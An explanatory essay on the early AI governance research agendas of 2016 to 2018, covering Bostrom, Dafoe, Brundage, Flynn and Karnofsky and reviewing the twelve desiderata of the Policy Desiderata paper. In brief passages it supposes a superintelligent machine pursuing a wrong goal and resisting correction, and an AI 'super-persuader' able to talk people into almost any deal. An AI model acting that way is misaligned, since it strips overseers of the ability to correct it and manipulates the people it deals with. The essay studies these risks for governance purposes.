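# The early research agendas of AI governance, 2016 to 2018

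## AI policy before 2016 and the first writing on long-term AI policy

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the study of them. Much of the field's vocabulary, and many of the questions its researchers still ask, come from a small number of papers, reports and talks that appeared between 2016 and 2018. Philosophers and political scientists at Oxford wrote some of them, and security researchers, law professors and analysts at national security think tanks wrote others. These groups differed on what the problem was. By then, machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, had begun to match people at recognizing images and playing games. Very few people worked full time on what governments and companies should do if that progress continued.

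### The setting, 2014 to 2016

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine far more capable than people could pursue a badly specified goal in ways that nobody could stop. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe said the book had a huge effect on awareness of the dangers of advanced AI.

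In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark, accompanied the letter. Most of its questions were technical: how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to make sure the specification is what people would want, how to keep attackers out, and how to keep the ability to correct a system once it is running. A smaller set, on jobs, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, was for economists and lawyers. Before the meeting the subject had been close to taboo among AI researchers. In the interview with Wiblin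 and Harris, Dafoe passed on a story of a doctoral student and a supervisor who ran into each other in Puerto Rico, neither having known that the other cared about it.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Lee had predicted that he would win by a near-landslide, and after two defeats he said he was speechless. Dafoe used the match as an allegory in *The AI Revolution and International Politics*, a 2017 talk in Boston at EA Global, the conference of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good). The lesson he drew was that societies should want at least a few years' notice before machines overtake people at strategically important tasks.

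In October 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on four public workshops, along with a national plan for AI research and development that touched on safety. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher at FHI, recommended the first report in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017) as a summary of much of the best thinking on short-term policy. He also told readers to be critical of its claim that government should do the same things today whatever time horizon it has in mind. If that claim were right, there would be little reason to study long-term AI policy separately.

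When *Wired* asked President Obama about superintelligence, he replied that his advisers did not consider it a pressing concern. Dafoe told his Boston audience that Obama had paused and sighed before answering, and took this as a sign that Obama had thought seriously about the subject, though a pause and a sigh are weak evidence of that. Dafoe had better grounds for his other observation, that many military and government reports had placed superintelligence so far in the future that officials felt no need to deal with it.

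### How much policy research there was

Worry about the social effects of AI is nearly as old as the field. In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) traced it to warnings by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1964 and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1976. The journal *AI & Society* began in 1987 and *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 1992. Neither won a lasting central place in discussions of governance, and Brundage guessed that this was because few people then saw the matter as urgent. Legal scholars later created a livelier forum, the We Robot conference series, which covered liability, accountability and military uses of robots. In the 2010s the large AI conferences also began to hold regular workshops on ethics and society.

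Brundage thought the existing literature on AI policy lacked both agreement about the nature of the challenge and any real connection to older scholarship on governing science and technology. Little of it dealt with systems much more capable than those of the day. In his career guide, Brundage estimated the share at less than 10 percent, though he published no count to support the figure. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of a talk Dafoe gave at Stanford in January 2018, went further and called scholarly attention to "the AI revolution" negligible. That was probably a fair description of work on advanced AI and world politics, but not of work on AI policy in general, which had appeared in journals for thirty years.

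### Governance and safety

Dafoe's (2018) FHI research agenda, *AI Governance*, distinguished two fields that share the aim of beneficial AI. AI safety is the technical work of making AI systems behave as intended. AI governance concerns the institutions around those systems, and in particular whether developers and users of advanced AI have the right goals and incentives, and the time, training, resources and organizational support, to act for everyone's benefit.

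*AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe 2019) distinguishes two senses of "governance". In the descriptive sense, it covers any processes people use to make and carry out decisions. In the normative sense, it means a good set of such processes, which usually implies that they are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. The early Oxford writing relies heavily on the normative sense, where the "AI governance problem" is how to devise the norms, policies and institutions that would best secure a good outcome.

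One of the main arguments for having a second field depends on "time", one of the items in that list of what developers need. In Boston, Dafoe reported a conjecture that getting an AI system to pursue the right values is not especially hard if its developers can test the finished system at length before they release it, much as drug companies run trials, but is almost impossible if they can't. If the conjecture holds, safety depends partly on whether rivals leave a developer time to test, which computer science cannot settle. The host, Nathan Labenz, objected that people have spent thousands of years failing to agree on what is good. Dafoe answered that the conjecture covered only a single person who already knew what they wanted, and that how a society should choose its goals was a further, harder question.

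Dafoe had no evidence for the conjecture and did not claim any. *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a workshop at the machine learning conference NIPS, listed it among several competing views. One was that safety is part of building a working product, so engineers will deal with it in due course. Another was that safety would add 10 to 1,000 percent to the cost of development. The most pessimistic was that the task is like a moon landing with no test launch beforehand. Institutions that give developers more time would matter a great deal if the difficulty falls in the middle of this range of views, and less if it falls at either end.

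### Superintelligence, general intelligence and transformative AI

Several terms for advanced AI were in use by 2016, and most were defined by comparing machines with people. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, meaning a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can. Researchers who surveyed experts often asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which in one common version meant a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

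Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to measure AI by its effects. Holden Karnofsky was deciding how much of the budget of Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, should go to AI risk, and for that purpose it did not matter whether a machine resembled a mind. He defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that left so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

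- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could be a technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

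Neither definition strictly implies the other, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The term "transformative AI" was useful because it included systems that could transform the world without being AGI. For example, a system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might do so while being useless at most other things.

Dafoe adopted the term "transformative AI" but defined it less strictly than Karnofsky. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris, he described it as AI that "could radically disrupt wealth, power, or world order". In the 2018 agenda he wrote of capabilities that could change how well people live, how rich they are or who holds power, on a scale "comparable to the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution". Including the nuclear revolution lowers the threshold, because nuclear weapons changed relations between the great powers within a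 few years while most people went on working and living much as before. One of Dafoe's examples in the interview was using AI to analyze images and undersea sensor data well enough to find most of the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which would undermine nuclear states' ability to strike back after an attack. This would clearly disrupt world order, but it would meet Karnofsky's definition only if it went on to drive a change on the scale of industrialization. Karnofsky said of a comparable leap in surveillance that whether it qualified would depend on what followed.

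The lower bar suited a political scientist because it brought narrow systems and nearer dates within the field, but it also made the term less precise. A few pages after the nuclear comparison, Dafoe quoted Karnofsky's formula to describe what AI was likely to do this century. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing the "extremely large magnitude" of the change it had in mind, since others used "transformative" for much smaller changes. By the time *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2019, scholars were increasingly using the term as an alternative to AGI and related terms, which focus most of the concern on systems that are human-like or very general.

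Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He called this view moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield at least 1 percent. He gave surveys little weight because respondents seemed to answer without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

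Dafoe cited a chance of about 10 percent within a decade and 25 percent within two for change on the nuclear scale or above. His footnote shows that these numbers came from a survey question about a much more demanding standard, AI better than all humans at all tasks. Taken at face value, they should understate the chance of clearing his lower bar. But the answers in that survey varied greatly with the wording. Dafoe's workshop slides reproduce a passage on a second group of respondents, who were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers who ran the survey considered this a logically similar question, yet the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance within 50 years and a 50 percent chance within 100. Dafoe warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable, but they showed that experts did not rule out early arrival, which was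 all his case for starting research required.

### Long-term AI policy as a line of work

The first descriptions of the new field were largely career advice. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, listed some of the questions AI policy experts would have to answer: who decides when a smarter-than-human system is safe to deploy, how to keep an organization from deploying one early for fear that another will do so first, and whether preventing an arms race would require a treaty. The same publisher, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, published Brundage's guide a day later, on 7 June 2017.

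Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI", and chose "societal" over "governmental" because companies and researchers make such decisions too. Short-term AI policy covered existing problems, such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term AI policy covered problems that much more advanced AI would create or make far worse. "AI strategy" was a name for the broadest long-term questions, such as whether it is better for few or many people to control AI. Brundage admitted that the distinction between short and long term was not sharp, since advanced AI might come sooner than people expected. People also came to disagree about which of the two deserved more effort.

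In his account, the field lacked people and proposals. His near-complete list of places doing serious long-term work, in the version of the guide that 80,000 Hours revised after 2017, has eight entries. They include Oxford, Cambridge, a few AI laboratories, and two think tanks with close ties to national security, one of them Harvard's Belfer Center, which had published the report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. He thought the work was urgent because solutions could take a long time to put in place, some questions are easier to settle while AI is less advanced and fewer interests are entrenched, and nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, so sudden advances remained possible. He still advised most newcomers with research experience to do research before advocacy, because there were so few good proposals to advocate. He also warned that clumsy work could do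 damage. For example, someone who told governments that AI confers a strategic advantage, and said too little about cooperation, might help start the arms race they feared.

Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment at FHI and managed its AI strategy program, carried that caution further in an essay of 27 September 2017, *Personal Thoughts on Careers in AI Policy and Strategy*. He thought the field was stuck because it lacked people skilled in "disentanglement research". According to EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, he defined this as research that disentangles ideas and questions in an area where "the core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined". His colleague Ben Garfinkel gave an example. People disagreed about whether AI would improve piecemeal, as industrial machinery did, or jump suddenly from roughly present levels to far beyond human ability, and they had trouble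 explaining their views to one another. A good classification of such scenarios would let a researcher claim that some policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C. Unlike the question "how will AI go?", that claim is specific enough for an economist or a lawyer to examine.

Flynn argued that most concrete policy work had to wait until someone did the disentangling. He did not know whether the law should protect intellectual property in machine learning more tightly or more loosely, whether a national AI laboratory was a good idea, or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents. A wrong law is hard to reverse, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. The only recommendations he would make to governments with any confidence were to fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He thought everyone else who wanted to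 help should build skills and take up positions of influence, so that they would be ready to act when the direction became clear.

A reader of the essay, klevanoff, replied that waiting for near-certainty was impractical, because more research on such complex problems might never produce much confidence and other people would write the policy in the meantime. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and think tanks in Washington were hiring. klevanoff argued that people who offered proposals early would frame the debate and be listened to later, and that if they held back, less careful people would take their place. The reply points to a gap in Flynn's argument. He considered the harm a bad early law could do but gave much less weight to laws that others would pass regardless, even though his point about reversibility applies to those as well. Some of the reviewers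 he consulted also doubted that disentanglement was as central as he made it. Flynn has since marked the essay as one he no longer endorses, but a later career profile, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, repeats that the key questions still lack a formal statement and that the field needs disentanglement research.

Dafoe's 2017 talks invited scholars to work on AI governance. In Boston, he began by arguing that although most wars are small, the two world wars caused most deaths in war, so a scholar who wants to reduce the harm should study the rare and enormous case. He applied the same reasoning to AI, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent probability to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction. When an audience member asked why anyone should build it given that risk, Dafoe replied that the benefits were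 also very large, above all in medicine, and that stopping was politically infeasible. His case for starting work at once rested mainly on this view that the technology will arrive whether or not institutions are ready for it. The CISAC abstract described a need for solutions by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

Dafoe repeated a remark from a conference held in early 2017 at Asilomar, California, that AI strategy stood where AI safety had stood two years before. He told Wiblin and Harris that strategy lagged because AI researchers, who saw the technology up close, had noticed the problem before social scientists and policymakers did. Academic habits made the lag worse. When he presented the subject at Yale, someone asked how he would be empirical about events that had not happened, and he conceded that data on the future are hard to get. He wanted models of technology races,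 surveys of publics and elites, measures of each country's capabilities, and draft safety standards. At the end of 2018, GovAI, the Oxford center that Dafoe directed, still described the field as in its infancy (GovAI, 2018).

Brundage, Flynn and Dafoe agreed that long-term AI policy was neglected and urgent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been independent, because they worked together at FHI, commented on one another's drafts and were all trying to recruit. Karnofsky commented on Flynn's essay and Dafoe's agenda, and Open Philanthropy helped to fund GovAI. The group also shared definitions. Flynn defined "AI strategy research", in wording adapted from Dafoe and from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, as the study of how humanity can "best navigate the transition" to advanced AI. The 2018 agenda defines AI governance in almost the same words, so this was a new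 name for the same subject.

### The main documents, 2014 to 2018

In these years, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also wrote a paper on how to evaluate long-term AI policies, and Brundage and the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with a large group of security and AI researchers.

| Date | Document and authors | Institution | The problem as the authors saw it |
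|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Superintelligence*, Bostrom | FHI, Oxford | A machine far more capable than people could pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. |
| January 2015 | *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark | Future of Life Institute | Making AI more capable would not by itself make it robust or beneficial. |
| May 2016 | *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | AI had a real chance of causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution within 20 years. |
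| October 2016 | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Government needed to respond to the AI that was already coming into use. |
| 2016, revised 2018 | *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn | FHI, Oxford | Policymakers had no general standard for judging policies on superintelligent AI. |
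| 2016 to 2018 | We Robot conference papers, mainly by legal scholars | Various law schools | Courts and regulators had to decide who answers for what robots and AI systems do. |
| June 2017 | *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage | FHI and 80,000 Hours | Too few people were working on policy for highly capable AI. |
| 2017 | *The AI Revolution and International Politics*, Dafoe | Yale and FHI | Competition between firms and states could leave no time to make AI safe. |
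| July 2017 | *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan | Belfer Center, Harvard | AI could change military and intelligence power as deeply as earlier strategic technologies had. |
| September 2017 | *Personal Thoughts on Careers in AI Policy and Strategy*, Flynn | FHI, in a personal capacity | The main questions were too vague for most researchers to work on. |
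| February 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues | FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI and others | Attackers could turn ordinary advances in AI to harmful ends. |
| August 2018 | *AI Governance*, Dafoe | FHI, Oxford | The world lacked the norms, policies and institutions to manage the arrival of advanced AI. |

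## Policy desiderata for a transition to superintelligent AI

Flynn thought most concrete policy work had to wait until researchers understood the problem better. A paper he had already begun with Bostrom and Dafoe, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), offers one way to advise policymakers in the meantime. It lists twelve desiderata, meaning properties that a good policy should have, and leaves the design of actual policies to later work.

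*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* appeared as a working paper in 2016. Version 4.3 followed in 2018, and Oxford University Press published the text as a book chapter in 2020. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn began the 2016 version by claiming that superintelligence could plausibly arrive within decades or a century. By 2018 they were more guarded, calling it a "speculative prospect" and declining to argue that it was plausible. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary that one reader posted online, the 2016 text only hinted at the "vector field approach" that later gave the paper its subtitle. The heading of the final group of desiderata also changed from "Mode" to "Process", and three desiderata in that group replaced a single one called "Responsibility and wisdom". The reader did not compare the versions section by section,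 so there may be other differences.

### The vector field method

The paper considers what would follow if superintelligence arrived this century. In this scenario, cheap machines can do almost all human work, including scientific research, and may quickly build better versions of themselves. Economic growth would then speed up, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. A footnote cites surveys in which most machine learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, but the argument does not depend on them. Readers who reject the assumption can treat the rest as an intellectual exercise.

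Even readers who accept it will disagree about what a good future looks like. The authors could have defended one moral theory, or taken several theories in turn and worked out what each implies. They chose instead to ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change a reader's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. In the paper, the points are moral and political positions, and each arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move. The method has four steps:

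1. Take the weight X that a reader gives to some goal today, such as economic equality.
2. Identify special circumstances Y that the arrival of superintelligence would create, and that are absent or much weaker now.
3. Work out the weight f_Y(X) that the same reader should give the goal in those circumstances.
4. Repeat this for readers with very different values of X, and look for a pattern.

Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 10, a libertarian gives equality a weight of 2 and a socialist gives it 8. If the circumstances add 1 to any starting weight, the weights become 3 and 9. The two disagree as much as before, but both should now want policy to do somewhat more about equality. The function can also be more complicated than adding a constant. For example, both might conclude that some kinds of inequality no longer matter and that others matter more.

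The method is useful only if f follows some pattern across ideologies. If superintelligence had different and unrelated implications for every ideology, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table", and moral theories would again have to be examined one at a time. The paper argues that some patterns exist but does not quantify them, and it uses the notation to organize verbal arguments.

A footnote adds a universalizability condition, which excludes advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. Suppose the special circumstances give A and B more reason than usual to harm each other. The common pattern could be summarized as "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", but neither A nor B wants a world in which both follow that advice, so it does not qualify as a desideratum.

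### Efficiency

The first four desiderata concern how much there will be for everyone to share. *Expeditious progress* matters more than usual because superintelligence could greatly extend what people can achieve, including much longer and healthier lives and the settlement of other star systems. The goal is for humanity to reach that potential eventually, and soon enough for people alive today to benefit. Readers will weigh these two aims differently, since someone who cares mainly about distant generations can tolerate delay more easily than someone who hopes AI will cure aging in their own lifetime.

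The paper includes *AI safety* because it considers the risk of destruction, including human extinction, plausibly not very small. It calls for techniques that keep a superintelligent system behaving as intended without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance, and for conditions that encourage developers to use them. It includes *non-turbulence* because rapid change might lead governments to pass bad laws in haste or good ones too late, and existing agreements might break down. The danger is greater between countries, because international institutions are weaker and usually take years or decades to agree on new rules.

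The fourth efficiency desideratum, *conditional stabilization*, is the most contentious item on the list. It addresses the possibility that states, firms or individuals fail to coordinate, with catastrophic results. Superintelligence might lead to a weapon that could destroy humanity and is cheap and easy to build once invented. Developers might also neglect safety to be first, a danger that Bostrom and two colleagues had modeled in 2016. The desideratum is that if only drastic measures could prevent such a catastrophe, somebody takes them in time. That might require intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous technology or knowledge, or the option to create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

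Bostrom (2017) had listed conditional stabilization as a desired property in slides for a talk, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. He connected it with the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that at some level of technology any small group of reasonably competent people could destroy the world, whatever others did afterwards. He also proposed that leading developers credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence, which would make a powerful central authority somewhat less alarming to outsiders.

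The word "conditional" makes the desideratum easier to accept. Most people who fear extinction more than surveillance would want the option in an emergency that nothing milder could stop. But nobody can build a worldwide monitoring system on the day it is needed, so in practice the desideratum may require having that capacity in place even if the emergency never comes. In its discussion of inequality, *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* warns that automated surveillance could help a regime survive without the support of its public or its elites. It does not explain who would decide when the emergency had begun or ended. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a favorable response to the paper, says global surveillance "seems terrible on the face of it" and asks whether there are more gradual options.

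Bostrom and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as improving existing international institutions and solving today's coordination problems as practice for harder ones. But they also suggest that it might be better to prefer paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilize the world if necessary. Most governments would probably accept this only if they expected to be that actor or its close ally. If each government tries to secure one of those positions, the advice encourages the race that Bostrom and colleagues want to avoid, and it seems like something their universalizability condition should exclude.

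### Allocation

*Universal benefit* is a form of compensation for risk. The paper gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If building superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, she bears part of that risk without having joined the project or agreed to it. Fairness normally requires people who endanger others to compensate them. Nobody could compensate her after an extinction, so the paper concludes that she should get a share of the benefits if things go well.

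They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which asks policymakers to consider compensating people for the probability of harm when full compensation after the event is impossible or unlikely. They add that careless use of the principle could discourage useful experiments, because it might charge innovators for the risks they create without rewarding them for the benefits. They do not discuss the further limitation that people can receive a share of the gains without having consented to the risk, and that those who would refuse it at any price still cannot stop it.

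An argument from self-interest, which borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a veil of ignorance, may persuade readers who care little about fairness. Nobody yet knows who will create superintelligence, or when or where. Since an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich, most actors would gain from an insurance scheme that spreads some of the gains. The same is plausibly true of power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. The argument is strongest early on, because a company or country that believes it is well ahead has less reason to join the scheme.

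*Epsilon-magnanimity* takes its name from the letter mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity. It follows from the possibility that the economy becomes so large that a tiny share of it could satisfy many values that today lose out because they cost too much. The authors' main example is an income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, paid for with 5 percent of world output. For the 2018 population, the arithmetic is:

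- 7.6 billion people × $40,000 = $304 trillion a year
- $304 trillion ÷ 0.05 = about $6 quadrillion of world output

World output in 2017 was about $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for purchasing power. The economy would therefore have to grow roughly 50 to 75 times larger, which takes about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson expects that the economy would double every year or even every month once computers could run emulations of human brains, in which case six doublings would take between six months and six years. Whether people now alive could realistically expect the income therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate.

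Five percent is only half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give to charity, according to the paper. In its example, though, 5 percent comes to more than twice the world output of 2017, and whoever controlled the wealth would have to agree to give that share away.

This desideratum also shows that f need not add the same amount to every starting weight. Imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers who want cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy she permits factory farming. As the economy grows, the cost of restricting it matters less, until even her slight concern is enough for her to restrict it. A planner who cares a great deal about animals does so sooner, and one who does not care at all never does. In a rich enough world, then, it matters little how much a planner cares about animals, as long as she cares at all. The authors therefore think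 it more important to keep altruism from falling to zero than to raise its average level.

They limit the desideratum to values that face little objection apart from their cost. Growth can pay for both a nature reserve and a cathedral, but it does not reconcile two groups that want opposite laws.

*Continuity* is the last of the allocation desiderata. The authors distinguish concentration, in which wealth or power becomes more unequal, from permutation, in which the people who have it in future are not those who have it now. They do not claim that either is likely, only that extreme versions are more likely during a transition to superintelligence than at other times. Four developments could produce them:

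- Machines replace workers, so more income goes to owners of capital, who are already a narrower group than wage earners.
- The first developer gains such a large advantage that it can decide the future for everyone else.
- Rapid change makes some investments and skills worthless and others enormously valuable.
- Automated security lets rulers do without broad support and keep more of a country's output for themselves.

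Continuity is hard to call neutral, since people who have little now have less reason to want things to stay as they are. The paper concedes in a footnote that if everyone's position were reassigned at random, the poor would gain on average at the expense of existing elites. It replies that people who favor redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, not just for a few of the poor to trade places with the rich. That is a fair point about egalitarian observers, but it does not answer a poor person who would prefer random reassignment.

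### Population

The two population desiderata arise because people may create digital minds whose interests matter morally. *Mind crime prevention* means avoiding or minimizing the mistreatment of sentient digital minds. "Mind crime" refers to computations that are wrong because of what happens inside them, regardless of their effects on the outside world. The paper gives four reasons to take the danger seriously. Policymakers have no experience of considering the welfare of software, and the idea may seem as silly to them as the first laws against animal cruelty seemed to many people. A mind running on a chip has no face or voice to show distress. It may also differ so much from a human or animal mind that nobody can be sure what would count as mistreating it. Finally, digital minds are easy to copy, so a great deal of suffering could occur in a short time.

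The harm could also be accidental. Training a machine learning system often involves creating large numbers of agents, for example to compete against one another or to test different settings. According to the paper, it is unclear how sophisticated such agents can become before some of them are sentient, and the problem may arise well before AI reaches human level. Concern about digital minds later became a research subject of its own.

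Mind crime also shows a limit of the vector field method, which allows readers to hold different values but assumes they agree about the circumstances. Someone who is certain that no computer program can feel anything may hate cruelty as much as anyone and still see no reason to change policy.

*Population policy* addresses how quickly digital minds could multiply. In rich countries, people can have as many children as they like, and the state supports children whose parents don't support them. That arrangement would collapse if a parent could make a million children in an afternoon. Without some control on numbers, average income could fall to subsistence level, and many of the new minds might work as hard as possible until they no longer covered their costs and somebody shut them down. The paper favors controls, and one possibility it mentions is requiring anyone who wants to create a mind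 to first set aside enough money to give it an adequate life.

Copying would also threaten elections. Suppose some digital minds have the vote, either because people think they deserve it or because they have enough influence to obtain it. Each could then make copies that share its political preferences, until the copies outnumber human voters. The authors say a democracy would have three options:

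1. It could deny equal votes to some persons, even digital minds that are equivalent to human beings in how they function and what they experience.
2. It could restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote.
3. It could accept that political power goes to whoever is willing and able to pay for the most copies.

Each option gives up something that democracies take for granted: equal votes for equal persons, the freedom to have children, or elections that money cannot simply buy. A footnote describes two ways of giving up equal votes. In one, votes would be inherited and divided, so a voter who made one copy would share a single vote with it, and the same rule would apply to biological children. This would remove the incentive to multiply, but the value of a person's vote would depend on how many relatives they had. The other, suggested by Hanson, would give more voting power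 to minds running on faster computers. That would stop anyone from gaining influence by running many slow, cheap copies, but it would favor minds rich enough to afford the speed.

The paper does not formally adopt any of the three options, though the desideratum's call for coordinated decisions about which beings to create points toward the second.

### Process

The remaining desiderata describe how people should make decisions during the transition. The first is *first-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding*, which decision-makers need because they may face deep philosophical or religious questions and old assumptions may no longer apply. Wisdom here means the ability to get the most important things at least roughly right, and to change one's mind about them when necessary. A leader who cannot follow a technical argument will struggle to know which experts to trust when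 they disagree.

*Adaptability* is the ability to revise laws and moral norms that new circumstances undermine. The paper's clearest example is consent. Many acts that would be wrong if imposed are acceptable if the other person agrees, which is why consent is so important in contracts, medicine and relations between states. But if a "super-persuader", an AI system, could talk almost any unaided person or group into almost any position or deal, a person's agreement would reveal little about whether the deal was good for them. The law could then no longer treat consent as nearly sufficient to make a deal acceptable. The paper suggests that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the transaction, much as the law gives extra protection to children. An adviser would help only if people could be confident that it was on their side, which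 would be difficult because a super-persuader would be very good at giving that impression.

The paper then considers whether political participation would keep its value. People defend participation because voters contribute information, because it makes leaders take many interests into account, and because taking part is good in itself. A superintelligent system might gather the information and learn people's preferences without asking them. Only the last justification would then remain, and people might come to see it as "quaint and perverse" if their involvement made outcomes worse. The paper uses these examples only to show that familiar principles would need a fresh look, not to make specific claims about consent or participation. It adds that some of these principles may need more protection than they have today.

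The paper calls for *speed and decisiveness* because changes of historic importance might happen within months, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify. It therefore suggests that it may be desirable to be able to change constitutions quickly and to "decide and impose" global arrangements much faster than treaties allow.

Large numbers of people probably could not take part in decisions made that quickly. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that a focus on good and bad outcomes risks neglecting whether the procedures are legitimate. Their criticism is aimed at the whole debate over AI governance, but it applies here. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, also ask who should have a say and how legitimate global governance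 of AI should come about. None of the twelve desiderata answers either question. The process group requires decision-makers to be wise, fast and flexible, and a competent dictatorship could meet all three requirements.

Bostrom and colleagues could reply in two ways. The first is that the desiderata identify only considerations that deserve *extra* weight, so a reader who values legitimacy today should go on valuing it. But if speed gains weight and legitimacy does not, speed will outweigh legitimacy more often when the two conflict. The paper's own premises could also support giving legitimacy more weight, because the decisions would affect everyone, might be irreversible and could leave a few people with enormous power. The second, stronger reply is that the speed desideratum can also be met by an ability to slow AI development enough for ordinary decision-making to keep up, which would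 let decision-makers act in time without excluding the public.

### Neutrality and the ranking of policies

The paper claims to be only "somewhat neutral", and only between views that are common among influential actors. It starts from the aim of an inclusive future that fulfills humanity's potential and shows consideration for beings of all kinds. A nationalist who wants one country to dominate, or a religious believer who thinks superintelligence should never exist, would not share that aim. The paper does state that the case for universal benefit depends on caring about fairness, and that the case for continuity depends on disliking upheaval. The list is therefore better understood as a set of conditional arguments, each addressed to people who already have a particular concern, than as advice that is equally good for everyone.

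*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* interprets the method as saying that facts matter separately from values, and calls it funny that anyone needed to say so. A commenter replied that the method also requires facts to matter to different people in a shared way. If one person thinks mainly about material consumption and another about dignity and relationships, the same fact may have almost unrelated implications for each. The commenter's version is closer to the original paper's account of f, and it identifies the claim the paper most needs to defend. The paper supports that claim with plausible examples, but does not check whether the implied policy changes go in the same direction across a range of real ideologies.

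The reader also thought that the allocation and process desiderata would apply to any technological revolution, and that the details of AI mattered most for efficiency and population. If so, about half the list is less specific to superintelligence than the paper's framing suggests, but that half would also be useful to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming. The reader did not know what share of the important desiderata the authors thought they had found, or why it was worth listing them so early. The authors say repeatedly that the list is incomplete.

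The list of desiderata is meant to help people evaluate concrete proposals, but it cannot rank most of them because it gives directions for policy without weighting them. A treaty that slows development for twenty years probably does better on safety and non-turbulence than a plan for a small coalition to build superintelligence quickly and share the proceeds. The coalition plan does better on expeditious progress, and possibly on stabilization. A reader who agrees with all twelve desiderata could choose either. The list can still show that one proposal is better than another if it does better on some counts and no worse on the rest. It can also reveal what a proposal has overlooked, such as a safety plan with no provision for who gets the benefits.

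Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to reduce the number of value judgments their readers had to share. This works for setting general directions, but not for choosing between two policies that each do better on different desiderata. They acknowledge that concrete proposals would have to fit the capacities, resources and political constraints of whoever carried them out. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents an AI-powered tool intended to compare hundreds of policies against explicit criteria and show the trade-offs. Its designers ask whether policy analysis can be value-neutral, and aim to make value judgments visible so that others can contest them.

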